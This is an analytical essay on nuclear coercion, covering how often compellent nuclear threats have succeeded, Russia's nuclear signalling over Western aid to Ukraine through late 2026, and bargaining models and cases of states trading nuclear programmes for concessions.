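Downes and Glaser leave out the Korean War because they do not think the United States made a nuclear threat. China knew the American demands from the negotiations, but Downes and Glaser review the ways Washington supposedly delivered the threat and conclude that none stands up to scrutiny. They cite Sechser and Fuhrmann and the historian Rosemary Foot, among others. Stalin's death in March 1953, about four months before the armistice, may also have made the communist side more willing to settle.

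Eisenhower and Dulles may have sincerely believed that they had frightened China. They also had a strong reason to say so, since their defence policy relied heavily on nuclear weapons. Their intentions matter little if the threat never reached China. Even without a specific threat, China could have feared nuclear attack, given the American arsenal and the atomic bombing of Japan only eight years earlier. That would make Korea a possible case of general compellence, which is much harder to demonstrate.

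There are good reasons to exclude Korea, but doing so affects the result. Downes and Glaser describe it as the only possible success among the cases they left out for reasons other than deterrence or threats aimed at allies. Counting it would raise their total to four successes in eleven cases.

Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, warns that the less precisely people talk about nuclear threats, the more fear "nuclear manipulators" can create. Imprecise accounts of past threats can also be dangerous, because leaders who wrongly believe that a nuclear threat ended the Korean War may be tempted to make another.

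### How much ten threats can establish

Three successes in ten attempts is a rate of 30%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. That range includes the 20% success rate for all threats by nuclear-armed states, the 32% for other states and Sechser's 41% for compellent threats in general. Ten threats are therefore too few to show whether mentioning nuclear weapons makes a demand more or less likely to succeed.

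The rate also depends on a few judgements about individual cases.

| Change to the list | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Leave out Nixon's alert and the note to Egypt, which barely qualify | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| Add Korea as a success | 4 of 11 | 36% |
| Leave out Japan, where the United States had already used the bomb | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| Count only successes with no serious rival explanation or trade | 1 of 10 | 10% |

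(The last row keeps China, on the view that Cho's explanation is the weaker one.)

The sample is also too small to test the two-route theory. Two of the four threats that were at least partly a surprise succeeded, compared with one of the other six. If the three successes had fallen at random among the ten threats, at least two of them would have been among the four surprise threats about one time in three.

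A pattern that fits Kroenig's view is a little stronger. All three successes came from a challenger with a large nuclear advantage over its target. Roughly five of the ten threats fit that description: those against Japan, the Soviet Union in 1962 and Egypt, and both threats against China. All three successes would fall among those five by chance about one time in twelve. Counting Nixon's alert in this group, because North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, would make it one time in six. The pattern is suggestive, but it would be easy to find one like it in so few cases, and Japan accounts for part of it.

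Preble and Ruiz reject this way of counting. They argue that each crisis happened once, to particular people, and that history "offers understanding, not prediction". The Cuban case gives them some support, since a different officer on B-59 might have changed the result. But they also generalise from the same crises when they conclude that superior nuclear powers could frighten their opponents but not compel them, and a few cases can't establish a rule in either direction.

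Case histories can refute a claim that something never happens. If even one of the three successes is real, nuclear compellence is possible, and the second threat against China is fairly good evidence that it is. Sechser and Fuhrmann's broader claim that "nuclear blackmail does not work" is therefore too strong, although elsewhere they allow for rare exceptions. Dan Reiter, in his review for Trager and colleagues, compares nuclear coercion to a fire axe kept behind glass, which is useful, but only in narrow and dire circumstances.

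The successful threats also had limited aims. In 1945 the United States was finishing a war that Japan had begun against it. In 1962 it wanted to undo a deployment only weeks old, and it made concessions to get the missiles removed. In 1969 the Soviet Union wanted talks after China had ambushed its soldiers. In all three cases, the challenger was not trying to take something from a country that had left it alone. Khrushchev's demands over Berlin came closest to that, because Western troops had been there since 1945, and he failed twice.

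The list also does not include a state making a nuclear threat to save itself from destruction. Downes and Glaser write that nuclear powers have almost never had such vital interests at stake, and that Israel in 1973 probably came closest. They left out Israel's nuclear signals in that war because these were aimed at the United States, not at Egypt or Syria.

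## Russia's nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine

Since Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, its officials have referred to nuclear weapons hundreds of times. Russia's threats have not worked equally well for all its aims. NATO has kept its forces out of the war, as Russia wanted, but Western governments have sent most of the conventional weapons they at first withheld, and Ukraine has refused to surrender or hand over land it still holds.

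Keeping NATO out of the war is deterrence, and making Ukraine give up territory is compellence. Stopping weapons deliveries can be either, depending on whether they have begun.

### How many threats?

Voice of America, a US government broadcaster, counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between the invasion and December 2024. Schneider's *How Russian Coercion Diminished Deterrence, Shifted Nuclear Balance* cites a survey that found more than 200 in 2022–23 alone. Perkovich thinks Russia made only one serious threat.

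The fullest record is an index by the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) and the Peace Research Center Prague. It sorts more than 400 statements and actions by Russia and the West, from autumn 2021 to January 2025, into categories that Horovitz and Smetana explain in *Documentation Nuclear Escalation Dynamics*. One category covers Russian statements of the form "if you do this, we will do that" that go beyond Russia's official nuclear doctrine. Another covers warnings that the war could get out of control, without stating an intention to use nuclear weapons. Horovitz and Smetana compare these warnings to Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance.

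Most Russian signals were warnings that the war could escalate out of control, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Chronological tracing of nuclear signalling between Russia and NATO during Ukraine war* (2025). Such a warning puts pressure on the other side only if that side believes the danger is real, and most of these warnings did nothing to increase the danger.

The index includes only public information, and its coding depends on judgement. It also leaves out Russia's pre-invasion demands about Ukraine's NATO membership and Western weapons deployments, so it is a better record of what Russia said about nuclear weapons than of everything Russia demanded.

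Perkovich proposes four questions for judging a verbal threat. Did the leader who can order a launch make or endorse it? Does it include a clear demand? Has the country suffered losses that meet its own criteria for nuclear use? Does the country need to act immediately to relieve the danger? He also asks whether any military activity is secret, hard to detect and rare, whether it involves nuclear weapons, and whether it looks more like preparation for an attack than protection of the country's own forces. The threat is more serious when more of the answers are yes.

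On 27 February 2022, President Vladimir Putin publicly ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto a special alert. Perkovich classes this as an allusion to nuclear weapons accompanied by a gesture, but not as an urgent threat. He does see an urgent threat in September and October 2022, when Russian forces were losing ground and American intelligence detected signs that Russia might be preparing to use nuclear weapons.

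The test also helps in assessing remarks by Dmitry Medvedev, the former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council. In December 2026, UNN's *You think, thousands of years of radiation* reported his claim that Russia could strike Britain, France and Germany without American retaliation. The remark is a weak threat by Perkovich's first two questions, because Medvedev can't order a launch and, in UNN's account, demanded nothing.

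Perkovich's method is meant to identify when nuclear use may be close, and he does not assess how threatened governments responded. A remark that fails his test can still frighten a government into delaying an arms shipment. The signs of greatest danger may also be poor tools of coercion, because an opponent must notice preparations for a strike before they can win concessions, and a state that intends to strike has reason to hide them.

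### Keeping NATO forces out

On the day of the invasion, Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. SWP's *Russia’s Catch-all Nuclear Rhetoric in Its War against Ukraine* examines this and later threats. The German version describes the warning as the start of a red line against direct intervention, which the West neither crossed nor challenged.

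Western leaders said they were staying out of the fighting to avoid war with Russia. In March 2022, NATO refused Ukraine's request for a no-fly zone, which would have required NATO to shoot down Russian aircraft. In May, President Biden wrote that the United States would not send troops to fight in Ukraine or attack Russian forces unless Russia attacked the United States or its allies.

But Biden had already said in December 2021 that sending American troops was not on the table. Putin's warning came more than two months later, so it cannot have caused that decision, though Russia's arsenal could have done so without any specific threat. Shortly before the invasion, Biden said that if Americans and Russians started shooting at each other, it would be a world war.

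*Securing Ukraine after the War* (2026), a paper from the Italian Institute of International Affairs, acknowledges that nobody can establish what NATO would have done if Russia had no nuclear weapons. It points to NATO's attack on Serbia in 1999 as a sign that Russia's arsenal made a difference. The comparison is helpful but loose, because Serbia was a small country that could do little damage to NATO members, whereas Russia could have hit European cities with conventional missiles. The United States also had no treaty obligation to fight for Ukraine.

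Lavikainen, a researcher at the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, calls Russia's nuclear blackmail the primary reason that NATO has not intervened. Russia's possession of a nuclear arsenal probably is the primary reason, given NATO's large conventional advantage, but the individual threats may have added little to its deterrent effect.

The threats did affect some smaller decisions. *Competition in Risk-Taking* (2022) notes that the Pentagon cancelled a routine long-range missile test because Russia might misinterpret it. In 2024, after French President Emmanuel Macron refused to rule out sending Western troops, Russia announced exercises in using tactical nuclear weapons. Brookings' *Nuclear brinkmanship in Putin's war* reports that Russia presented the exercises as a response to "provocative statements" by Western officials. No Western government openly sent troops to fight, but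 several had rejected Macron's idea well before Russia announced the exercises.

NATO also deterred Russia. Western weapons reached Ukraine through Poland and other NATO countries, and Russia did not openly bomb the depots there. France made its own nuclear gesture in March 2022, when Macron put three of its four nuclear-armed submarines to sea at once, according to Perkovich. Roy Allison argues in *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine* (2025) that the two sides gradually developed informal rules to control escalation. These rules left Western governments free to arm Ukraine as long as their own forces did not fight.

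### "Do not send weapons"

A threat meant to prevent a first arms delivery is deterrent, because the supplier can comply by doing nothing. Once deliveries have begun, the same threat is compellent, because the supplier has to stop something it is already doing. The United States and Britain had sent Ukraine anti-tank missiles before the invasion, so a general demand to stop arming Ukraine was compellent from the first day.

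With each new kind of weapon that Ukraine's supporters considered sending, Russia again had a chance to deter. "Do not send tanks" was a deterrent threat to Germany until it agreed to send some, and a compellent one after they arrived. Russia could therefore fail to prevent the delivery of one kind of weapon and still hope to deter the delivery of the next.

| Weapon or permission | Early Western position | Later decision |
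|---|---|---|
| Soviet-designed MiG-29 fighters | The United States turned down a Polish plan in March 2022 | Poland and Slovakia sent their own in spring 2023 |
| Western-designed heavy tanks | Germany resisted in April 2022 | Britain, Germany and the United States agreed in January 2023 |
| American F-16 fighters | Biden refused in January 2023 | He backed pilot training in May 2023, and the first jets arrived in summer 2024 |
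| ATACMS, an American ballistic missile | The United States refused in 2022 | Ukraine first used a shorter-range version in October 2023 and a longer-range one in spring 2024 |
| Firing ATACMS deep into Russia | The United States refused for most of 2024 | Biden gave permission in November 2024 |

Russia issued frequent warnings during these debates. *A Timeline of Russia's Nuclear Threats Against the West*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, lists Medvedev's claim in February 2023 that arms supplies could cause a global nuclear catastrophe, and Putin's announcement a month later that Russia would station nuclear weapons in Belarus.

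Some Western leaders held weapons back because they feared escalation. Perkovich cites an April 2022 report that German Chancellor Olaf Scholz had given the risk of nuclear war as a reason for refusing to send tanks. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia's Managed Escalation in Ukraine* says the Biden administration feared "unconventional escalation" if Ukraine fired ATACMS missiles at military targets in Crimea. Ukraine hit an airfield in Crimea with the missiles in April 2024, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

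Other evidence of fear is weaker than it looks. Schneider writes that Biden rejected Poland's aircraft offer by saying it meant "World War III". But Biden used the phrase in March 2022 to explain why he wouldn't send planes and tanks with American crews, which would have been direct intervention. The remark doesn't explain why he wouldn't give Ukraine some old fighters for its own pilots to fly.

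Officials also gave practical reasons for the delays. Colin Kahl, then a senior Pentagon official, said in January 2023 that the American Abrams tank was expensive and hard to train on and maintain. The Pentagon worried about running short of ATACMS missiles, and Ukrainian pilots needed months of training before they could fly F-16s in combat. Officials may have been sincere about these reasons, or they may have found them easier to admit to than fear of Russian escalation.

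### The 2024 change in doctrine

Russia's clearest attempt to deter a particular Western decision came in September 2024, while Washington and London were discussing whether to let Ukraine fire American and British missiles deep into Russia. On 12 September, Putin said that this would put NATO countries at war with Russia. On 25 September, he announced changes to Russia's official conditions for using nuclear weapons.

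The previous doctrine, from 2020, allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened the existence of the Russian state. The new one required only a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It also treated an attack by a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear one as a joint attack by both, a description that plainly fit Ukraine and its suppliers.

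In mid-November, Biden allowed Ukraine to fire ATACMS missiles into Russia, a decision officials linked to the arrival of North Korean troops on Russia's side. Ukraine fired them into the Bryansk region on 19 November, the same day Putin signed the new nuclear doctrine. Two days later, Russia struck the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a conventionally armed Oreshnik, a new missile that can carry nuclear warheads. Horovitz and Smetana code the first use of such a missile as tacit nuclear signalling.

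The threat did not prevent the strikes. It may have delayed them by about two months, but Biden was already refusing permission before Putin proposed the new doctrine, and a US presidential election was due on 5 November.

### Threats against Ukraine itself

Putin's most serious threat came after Ukraine routed Russian forces in the Kharkiv region. On 21 September 2022, he said Russia would use all its available weapons to defend its territorial integrity, and added, "This is not a bluff." On 30 September, he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia, although Russian forces fully controlled none of them and held nearly all of only one, Luhansk.

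By annexing the four regions, Russia tried to change the status quo on paper. If the regions were Russian, then Ukrainian troops advancing into them were invading Russia, and a threat to stop them was a threat to defend the homeland. *Competition in Risk-Taking* points out that the annexation also limited Putin's options, because he had staked Russia's territorial integrity on the outcome. In theory, a commitment like this makes a threat easier to believe.

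Ukraine did not accept the new status quo. On 1 October, its troops retook Lyman, a town in one of the annexed regions. In November, they retook the city of Kherson after Russian forces withdrew. Kherson was the only regional capital Russia had captured since the invasion began. Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response to either loss.

The danger was real. According to Perkovich, American intelligence agencies told Biden that there was up to a 50% chance of nuclear use if Russian lines collapsed and Russia's control of Crimea was in doubt. That military disaster never happened. If its chance was, say, 20%, the risk of it leading to nuclear use was at most 10%, which is still alarming. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons in the autumn of 2022.

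The United States publicly warned Russia of catastrophic consequences if it used nuclear weapons, and on 16 November the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Putin had already backed away in late October, when he claimed that Russia had only dropped hints in response to statements by Western leaders. Perkovich notes that Putin and other Russian officials later cited international condemnation as a reason for not making nuclear threats, though they had an interest in appearing responsible.

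Ukraine had given up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s, so it could not retaliate in kind. Under bargaining theory, it still had good reasons to resist, because it would lose a great deal by yielding and had little assurance that yielding would make it safe. Russia was already bombing its cities and had annexed land beyond the front line. A Ukrainian commander who halted his troops could expect the Russian army to regroup and attack again, whereas a NATO government could expect peace at home if it stayed out of the war.

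### Attacks on Russian soil and nuclear forces

On 6 August 2024, Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region and within weeks controlled several hundred square kilometres. President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine had kept its plans from its partners because many of them would have said the operation crossed the strictest of Russia's red lines. He argued that the operation showed those lines were illusory.

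Ukraine's incursion into Kursk is strong evidence that a nuclear arsenal does not protect every part of its owner's territory. But Ukraine never threatened Moscow or the survival of the Russian government, and Russia could push its troops back with conventional forces. Russia retook nearly all the land by spring 2025 with help from North Korean soldiers. This fits Avey's argument that attackers can exploit situations in which nuclear use would do the defender more harm than good. The incursion does not show what would have happened if Ukraine had kept advancing.

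On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russia's nuclear forces. Its agents smuggled drones into Russia in lorries and launched them at several air bases, some thousands of kilometres from the front. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and roughly half of those destroyed. The aircraft hit included bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, though Russia had been using them to launch conventional missiles at Ukraine.

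Russia's doctrine allows nuclear use after an attack on critical facilities that would disrupt its ability to retaliate. The loss of some bombers did not come close to doing that, because Russia still had its land-based missiles and submarines. Russia responded with large conventional missile and drone attacks on Ukrainian cities. Ukraine had good reason to expect a conventional response. But an attack on nuclear forces can be dangerous even if it leaves most of them intact, because the country attacked may not know what is coming next.

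Medvedev has since made it harder to believe that Russia acts on its stated criteria. In November 2026, *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* (Sanders, 2026) reported his claim that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia considered a nuclear strike. Indian Defense News' *Russian Leader Medvedev Warns of Possible Nuclear Strike* (2026) quotes him as explaining that Russia had held back because there was no "direct necessity". If a country announces that its opponents have crossed its threshold and then does nothing, they have less reason to fear crossing it again.

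### The demands in late 2026

Russia still hasn't persuaded Ukraine to give up the territory it wants. LBC's *Could the war in Ukraine be over in 2027?* reports that Russia controls about a fifth of Ukraine, including Crimea, which it annexed in 2014. Russia took this land by brute force. Daily Sabah's *Russia-Ukraine peace talks gain momentum, but how close is deal?* reports that Russia controls about 80% of the Donetsk region but demands that Ukraine withdraw from all four regions Russia annexed in 2022.

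American-brokered talks in Abu Dhabi on 10–11 November 2026 ended without a breakthrough. UNIAN's *Trump's Special Representative Revealed Details of Negotiations to End the War* identifies the Donetsk region as the main obstacle, because Russia wants all of it and Zelensky refuses to cede the land Ukraine still holds there. The Kyiv Independent's *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* reports that the parties had not set a date for another round as of 4 December.

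Ukraine has softened its position in one respect. Shortly before the November talks in Abu Dhabi, Zelensky offered to stop fighting along the current front line. He called this a "very big compromise" in an interview reported by Yeni Şafak's *Zelenskyy Says Ukraine Ready for Ceasefire on Front Line*. Russia would still hold the territory its army has taken, but Ukraine would not have to give up any more. Nearly five years of fighting are enough to explain the offer, and there is little reason to attribute it to nuclear threats.

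The 2022 annexation may have made a settlement harder. Daily Sabah notes that Russia has written the four regions into its constitution, so accepting the current front line would mean giving up land that is Russian under Russian law. Putin committed himself to this claim to make Ukraine yield, and when Ukraine refused, he could not easily reduce his demand.

Russia's threats also provide only a limited test of explicit nuclear compellence. Putin's threat of September 2022 was deterrent in form, since he told Ukraine not to take land that he claimed was Russian. He did not threaten to use a nuclear weapon unless Ukraine left Donetsk by a set date. A large arsenal and years of menacing language did not make Ukraine give up the land, but this does not show that such an ultimatum would have failed.

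### Whether delay counts as success

Analysts disagree most about whether the threats limited Western military aid. Lavikainen argues that they failed to coerce the West because it delivered an unprecedented amount of aid anyway. Allison concludes that Russia had "some success in constraining western military aid". Desyatnikov (2026), in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, agrees that the threats constrained aid under Biden, but thinks they had lost much of their force by late October 2025.

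These views are easier to reconcile if we separate new kinds of weapons from existing deliveries. Fear of escalation probably helped delay the first tanks and long-range missiles, a temporary success for deterrence. Compellence would have meant making a Western government end deliveries it had already begun, and there is no well-known case of a Russian nuclear threat doing that.

A temporary success can still matter in a war. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* says that Russia used nuclear references to limit the quantity, quality and use of Western aid and to prevent direct intervention. Russia failed in the sense that the West eventually sent the weapons. But a year's delay would have mattered to Russian commanders, because a missile can't destroy a depot that they have already moved.

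Gradual deliveries also helped the West overcome the threats. If NATO countries had sent every weapon at once, Russia might have seen a sudden danger and taken an enormous risk to stop it. Because they added one weapon at a time, Russia had to decide whether a slightly longer-range missile was worth a nuclear war, and NATO countries could watch its response before taking the next step. Delaying a weapon could therefore be both a concession to the threats and a way to get around them.

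We can't tell how long, if at all, Russia's threats delayed each weapon, because nobody knows when it would have arrived without them. Horovitz and Smetana's index counts signals, but it doesn't estimate how many months of delay they caused. A study could match the index with the dates when Ukraine requested each weapon and when each government approved and delivered it. It would also have to allow for training times and stocks, and for the possibility that Russia made more threats when it expected a decision. Otherwise, threats could appear to speed up deliveries because Russia made them just before governments approved the weapons.

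The Czech Republic and Poland sent Soviet-designed tanks in spring 2022, while German Chancellor Olaf Scholz was citing the danger of nuclear war. Like Germany, neither country has nuclear weapons, and both heard the same threats. The threats alone therefore can't explain Germany's caution, although sending Western-designed tanks may have seemed a bigger step.

Domestic politics also caused long delays. Biden asked Congress for a large aid package in October 2023, but Congress did not pass it until April 2024, mainly because of disputes among Republicans and disputes over the American border. That six-month delay was about as long as some that commentators attribute to fear of Russia's nuclear weapons.

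Officials' stated reasons are not conclusive evidence. A frightened government may deny its fear to avoid encouraging more threats, and Perkovich notes that NATO leaders wanted to reassure their voters that arming Ukraine was not too dangerous. Governments may also cite the risk of nuclear war when they are reluctant for other reasons, such as cost, because it is a more respectable excuse.

The change of American president makes the effect even harder to isolate. LBC reports that in November 2026 President Trump called Putin a "friend" and told European leaders to stop arming Ukraine. If deliveries then fall, anyone who simply compares threats with shipments could mistake the result of an American demand for an effect of Russia's nuclear weapons.

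## Concessions paid for weapons not built or given up

Weak states have sometimes gained more by threatening to build nuclear weapons than nuclear-armed states have gained by threatening to use them. In 1994, the United States promised North Korea, which had not yet tested a bomb, two power reactors and a yearly supply of oil in return for a halt to its plutonium production. *Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe, 2015) lists seven states that used their ability to make nuclear material as a bargaining chip, usually with the United States. These bargains, in which the challenger trades the weapons programme itself for concessions from the target, are the strongest exception to the rule that destructive weapons compel poorly.

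### Why a threat to build is easier to believe

Building a weapon, unlike launching a nuclear attack, can leave the challenger better off, because the weapon protects it. The challenger may therefore want to build one despite any concessions, and then the state offering them has to worry that no concession will be enough.

The threats also differ in who has the last chance to avoid the bad outcome. Volpe argues that the challenger has it when the threat is a nuclear attack, and the target can hope that the challenger will stop. When a state moves step by step towards a bomb, the last chance falls to the state it wants concessions from, which has to make them, attack or live with the result.

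Assurance is harder for a seller, though, because it has to show, year after year, that it is not building weapons in secret. A state that threatens an attack keeps its promise by not attacking, which everyone can see.

### When a programme earns a payment

*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) models indefinitely repeated bargaining between a state that can build nuclear weapons at a cost and a rival that can pay it not to. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the two states divide 100 units a year, and the first state gets 20. A finished weapon would raise its share to 40 and leave the rival with 60. If building costs the equivalent of 8 a year, the first state would end up with 32. Because a deal saves that 8, the rival can offer 12 extra units a year, which gives the first state the same 32 without a weapon and leaves the rival with 68 instead of 60.

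| Situation | Seller's yearly value if it builds | Buyer's yearly value if it attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building is affordable and attack is costly | 32 | 50 | The buyer pays 12 a year |
| Building is too expensive | 15 | 50 | The seller does not build, and the buyer pays nothing |
| Attack is cheap | 32 | 65 | The seller does not dare to build, and the buyer pays nothing |

In the last row, the buyer would rather attack and have 65 than face an armed rival and have 60. The seller knows this and stays unarmed for free. (The buyer still has no reason to attack a seller that is not building, because peace gives it 80.)

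The deal in the first row lasts because the buyer pays every year and the seller will start building if the payments stop. It also depends on the weapon being expensive for the seller. If it cost the seller only 1 unit a year, the seller would want 39, and the buyer would save almost nothing by paying. *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a blog post about an early version of the model, concludes that a buyer in this position loses interest in offering concessions. A seller can therefore sometimes benefit when its programme becomes more expensive.

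In *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, Spaniel (2016) summarises two reasons why deals to trade concessions for not building weapons can fail. A state that expects to lose its ability to build them also expects the other state to stop making concessions once it has, so it has reason to build while it can. The state offering concessions may also be unsure how capable the other is, or whether it has already started building.

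### Buyers who cannot see the weapon

Benson and Wen (2010), in *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, assume that the buyer cannot observe whether the seller has armed. A "motivated" seller values the weapon highly and would be dangerous with it, while a "normal" seller has no use for it unless attacked. The buyer knows only the odds of facing each type. It can attack or offer a payment for verified disarmament.

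In this model, a seller that is certain to arm never gets paid. If it were sure of a payment, it could skip the expense of arming and still collect. But a buyer that was sure the seller had not armed would offer nothing, so payments occur only when the buyer can't predict whether the seller will arm. The buyer must also be very worried about a motivated seller, think it probably faces one, and be able to buy that seller off for less than the cost of attacking an armed opponent.

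Suppose an attack would cost the buyer 10 if the seller is unarmed and 40 if it is armed, and a payment of 20 would satisfy even a motivated seller. If the chance that the seller has armed is one in three, an attack costs 20 on average, the same as paying. In equilibrium the buyer sometimes pays and sometimes attacks, so its uncertainty about whether the seller has armed can bring the seller either a payment or an attack. In the model, the chance of an attack equals the cost of the weapon divided by the help it would give the seller in a war. If the weapon costs 5 and would be worth 20 in a war, the buyer attacks a quarter of the time.

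Benson and Wen think North Korea fits this pattern. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, resisted inspections until 1992, announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty, and made a deal in 1994. The model can explain why such erratic behaviour attracted an offer, but not what happened to the deal, because the game ends when the seller accepts and the buyer can always verify that the seller has disarmed.

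### How close to a bomb a seller should be

Volpe argues that a state bargaining over its nuclear programme has the most leverage soon after it learns to make the material for a bomb, either by enriching uranium or by separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. Before then, its threat to build a bomb is weak and others can still stop the programme. Later, the threat is stronger, but the other side demands more dismantling and inspections, and the programme gains supporters at home who don't want to give it up.

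South Korea bargained too early, in 1975, when it had little more than contracts to buy a reactor and a reprocessing plant from France. It hoped to use them to keep American troops in the country. Washington threatened to reconsider the whole security relationship, and South Korea cancelled the plant purchase. North Korea bargained in 1994 from what Volpe (2017) considers the best position in *Atomic Leverage*, but by 2007 it had tested a bomb and was reluctant to disable its programme. Volpe finds the same pattern in Japan, which linked its nuclear future to the return of Okinawa from American control.

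The argument is plausible, but three countries are a small sample. South Korea may have failed because it depended on American troops, regardless of its technology, though Japan also depended on American protection and got Okinawa back. Iran is a harder case for the theory because it was within a few months of having enough material for a bomb when it reached a deal in 2015. Volpe allows for this, saying that a country with an advanced program can still reassure the other side if it makes large sacrifices at the start for modest rewards.

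### Promises in place of weapons

The best-known sellers mostly received part of what others had promised them, and then lost it or something more important.

| Seller | What it gave up | What it received | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1994 | Plutonium production, until late 2002 | Fuel oil, but not the two reactors | The deal collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |
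| Ukraine, 1994 | About 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads | Reactor fuel, American aid and pledges to respect its borders | Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded in 2022 |
| Libya, 2003 | Its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes | Relief from American sanctions and normal diplomatic relations | NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow its leader in 2011 |
| Iran, 2015 | Most of its enriched uranium and working centrifuges | Relief from nuclear sanctions | The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions |

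North Korea did not have to dismantle its plutonium plants until the promised reactors were nearly complete, so it kept its ability to build weapons. The United States and its partners delivered the oil, often late, but had barely begun the reactors by 2002. That year, American officials confronted North Korea with evidence that it was secretly working on uranium enrichment. The oil shipments stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its own reactor. In Spaniel's model, the threat to resume building keeps the other side making concessions. The threat did not keep the oil coming in this case, partly because the United States had discovered the enrichment work.

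Ukraine had warheads on its territory but Moscow controlled the launch codes, so keeping a usable arsenal would have been slow and expensive. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to attack it, but none of them promised to fight for it. They agreed to seek help from the UN Security Council if someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, but Russia has a veto there. The last warheads left in 1996, and Ukraine could not take them back when Russia broke its word.

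This is the commitment problem Spaniel describes, but disarmament alone does not explain the invasions. Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up Soviet weapons in return for the same pledges, and Russia has not invaded either. We also don't know what Russia would have done in the 1990s if Ukraine had tried to take control of the arsenal.

Libya had less to give up. According to Volpe, it had assembled three small groups of centrifuges by April 2002, and later took them apart and packed them in boxes. In return for giving up its program, it got relief from American sanctions that mostly punished its support for terrorism, which was a good deal for Libya. But its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had also hoped that the agreement would prevent an attempt to overthrow him. NATO intervened in 2011 because he was attacking a rebellion, and he might not have had a bomb by then even without the agreement. North Korea's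 government still said that the 2003 deal had been a way to disarm Libya before attacking it. When a state gives up its weapons program and is later attacked by governments it made the deal with, other states have reason to demand more for their own programs or refuse to give them up.

Iran's deal was more detailed. The Washington Institute, a think tank critical of the agreement, explained that Iran could use little more than 5,000 of its 19,000 centrifuges for enrichment and keep only 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, for 10 to 15 years. These limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. *Understanding the Iran Deal* (2015) notes that Iran also had to fill an unfinished reactor with concrete and store its surplus centrifuges under international supervision. Unlike the filling of the reactor, the storage of the centrifuges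 could be reversed.

The risk for Iran was obvious at the time. *on credibility* (2015), a blog post, criticised commentator David Frum's proposal that the next American president demand better terms when Iran would have dismantled much of its old programme but only begun to receive its money. Before Donald Trump took office, Spaniel warned in *What would happen if a President Donald Trump tore up the Iran nuclear deal?* that Iran would have no reason to comply if it expected punishment whatever it did. Trump left the deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, technically close to the 90% used in weapons.

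It is also doubtful that Iran gained much from its programme. Relief from sanctions imposed because of the programme would at best have put Iran back where it started, after years of lost trade. That makes the 2015 deal a weaker exception to the rule that weapons deter better than they compel than the oil for North Korea or the return of Okinawa.

### Attack before the weapon exists

Some states have attacked a weapons programme instead of paying for it to stop. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, before either country could make enough material for a bomb. The expected losses from an attack seem to matter a great deal. In 1994, according to Benson and Wen, American officials estimated that a war with North Korea would kill or wound 52,000 American troops and cause 490,000 South Korean military casualties. The United States instead promised North Korea fuel oil and reactors,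 a much smaller burden than war. It also considered striking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it could not persuade the Soviet Union to share the burden and accepted a nuclear-armed China.

Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, add that a rival with imperfect information will tend to watch a programme and attack only when a weapon seems imminent. The attack may come too late, or it may start a war over a weapon that was not coming. A programme can be easiest to destroy before its enemies feel much need to destroy it, so this need not conflict with Volpe's view that programmes are most vulnerable at their earliest stage.

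Iran suffered the later kind of attack. Israel began bombing it on 13 June 2025, two days before Iran and the United States were due to hold another round of nuclear talks, and American aircraft struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for several bombs after further enrichment, but American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a bomb.

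Attacking Iran had also become less risky, because in 2024 Israel had damaged its air defences and badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's most powerful ally. This moved Iran from the first row of the table towards the last, where a programme wins no concessions. A state in that row should stop its programme, but Iran did not. It may have misjudged the danger, or thought that stopping would not make it safe.

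The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June, AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reported terms under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive its sanctions without permanently ending them. The two sides still had to negotiate the nuclear details. By November the fighting had paused, but the American naval blockade remained.

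*Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026) describes a proposal from Pakistan and Qatar that would let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67%, enough for power stations. Iran would dilute its 60% uranium and readmit inspectors. In return it would get $6–9 billion of its own frozen money and an end to the blockade, and ships could again pass freely through the Strait of Hormuz. Allowing enrichment would be a real American concession, since the White House called its opposition to Iranian enrichment a "red line" in April. But the strait carries much of the world's oil, so the concession may owe as much to Iran's hold over shipping as to its nuclear programme.

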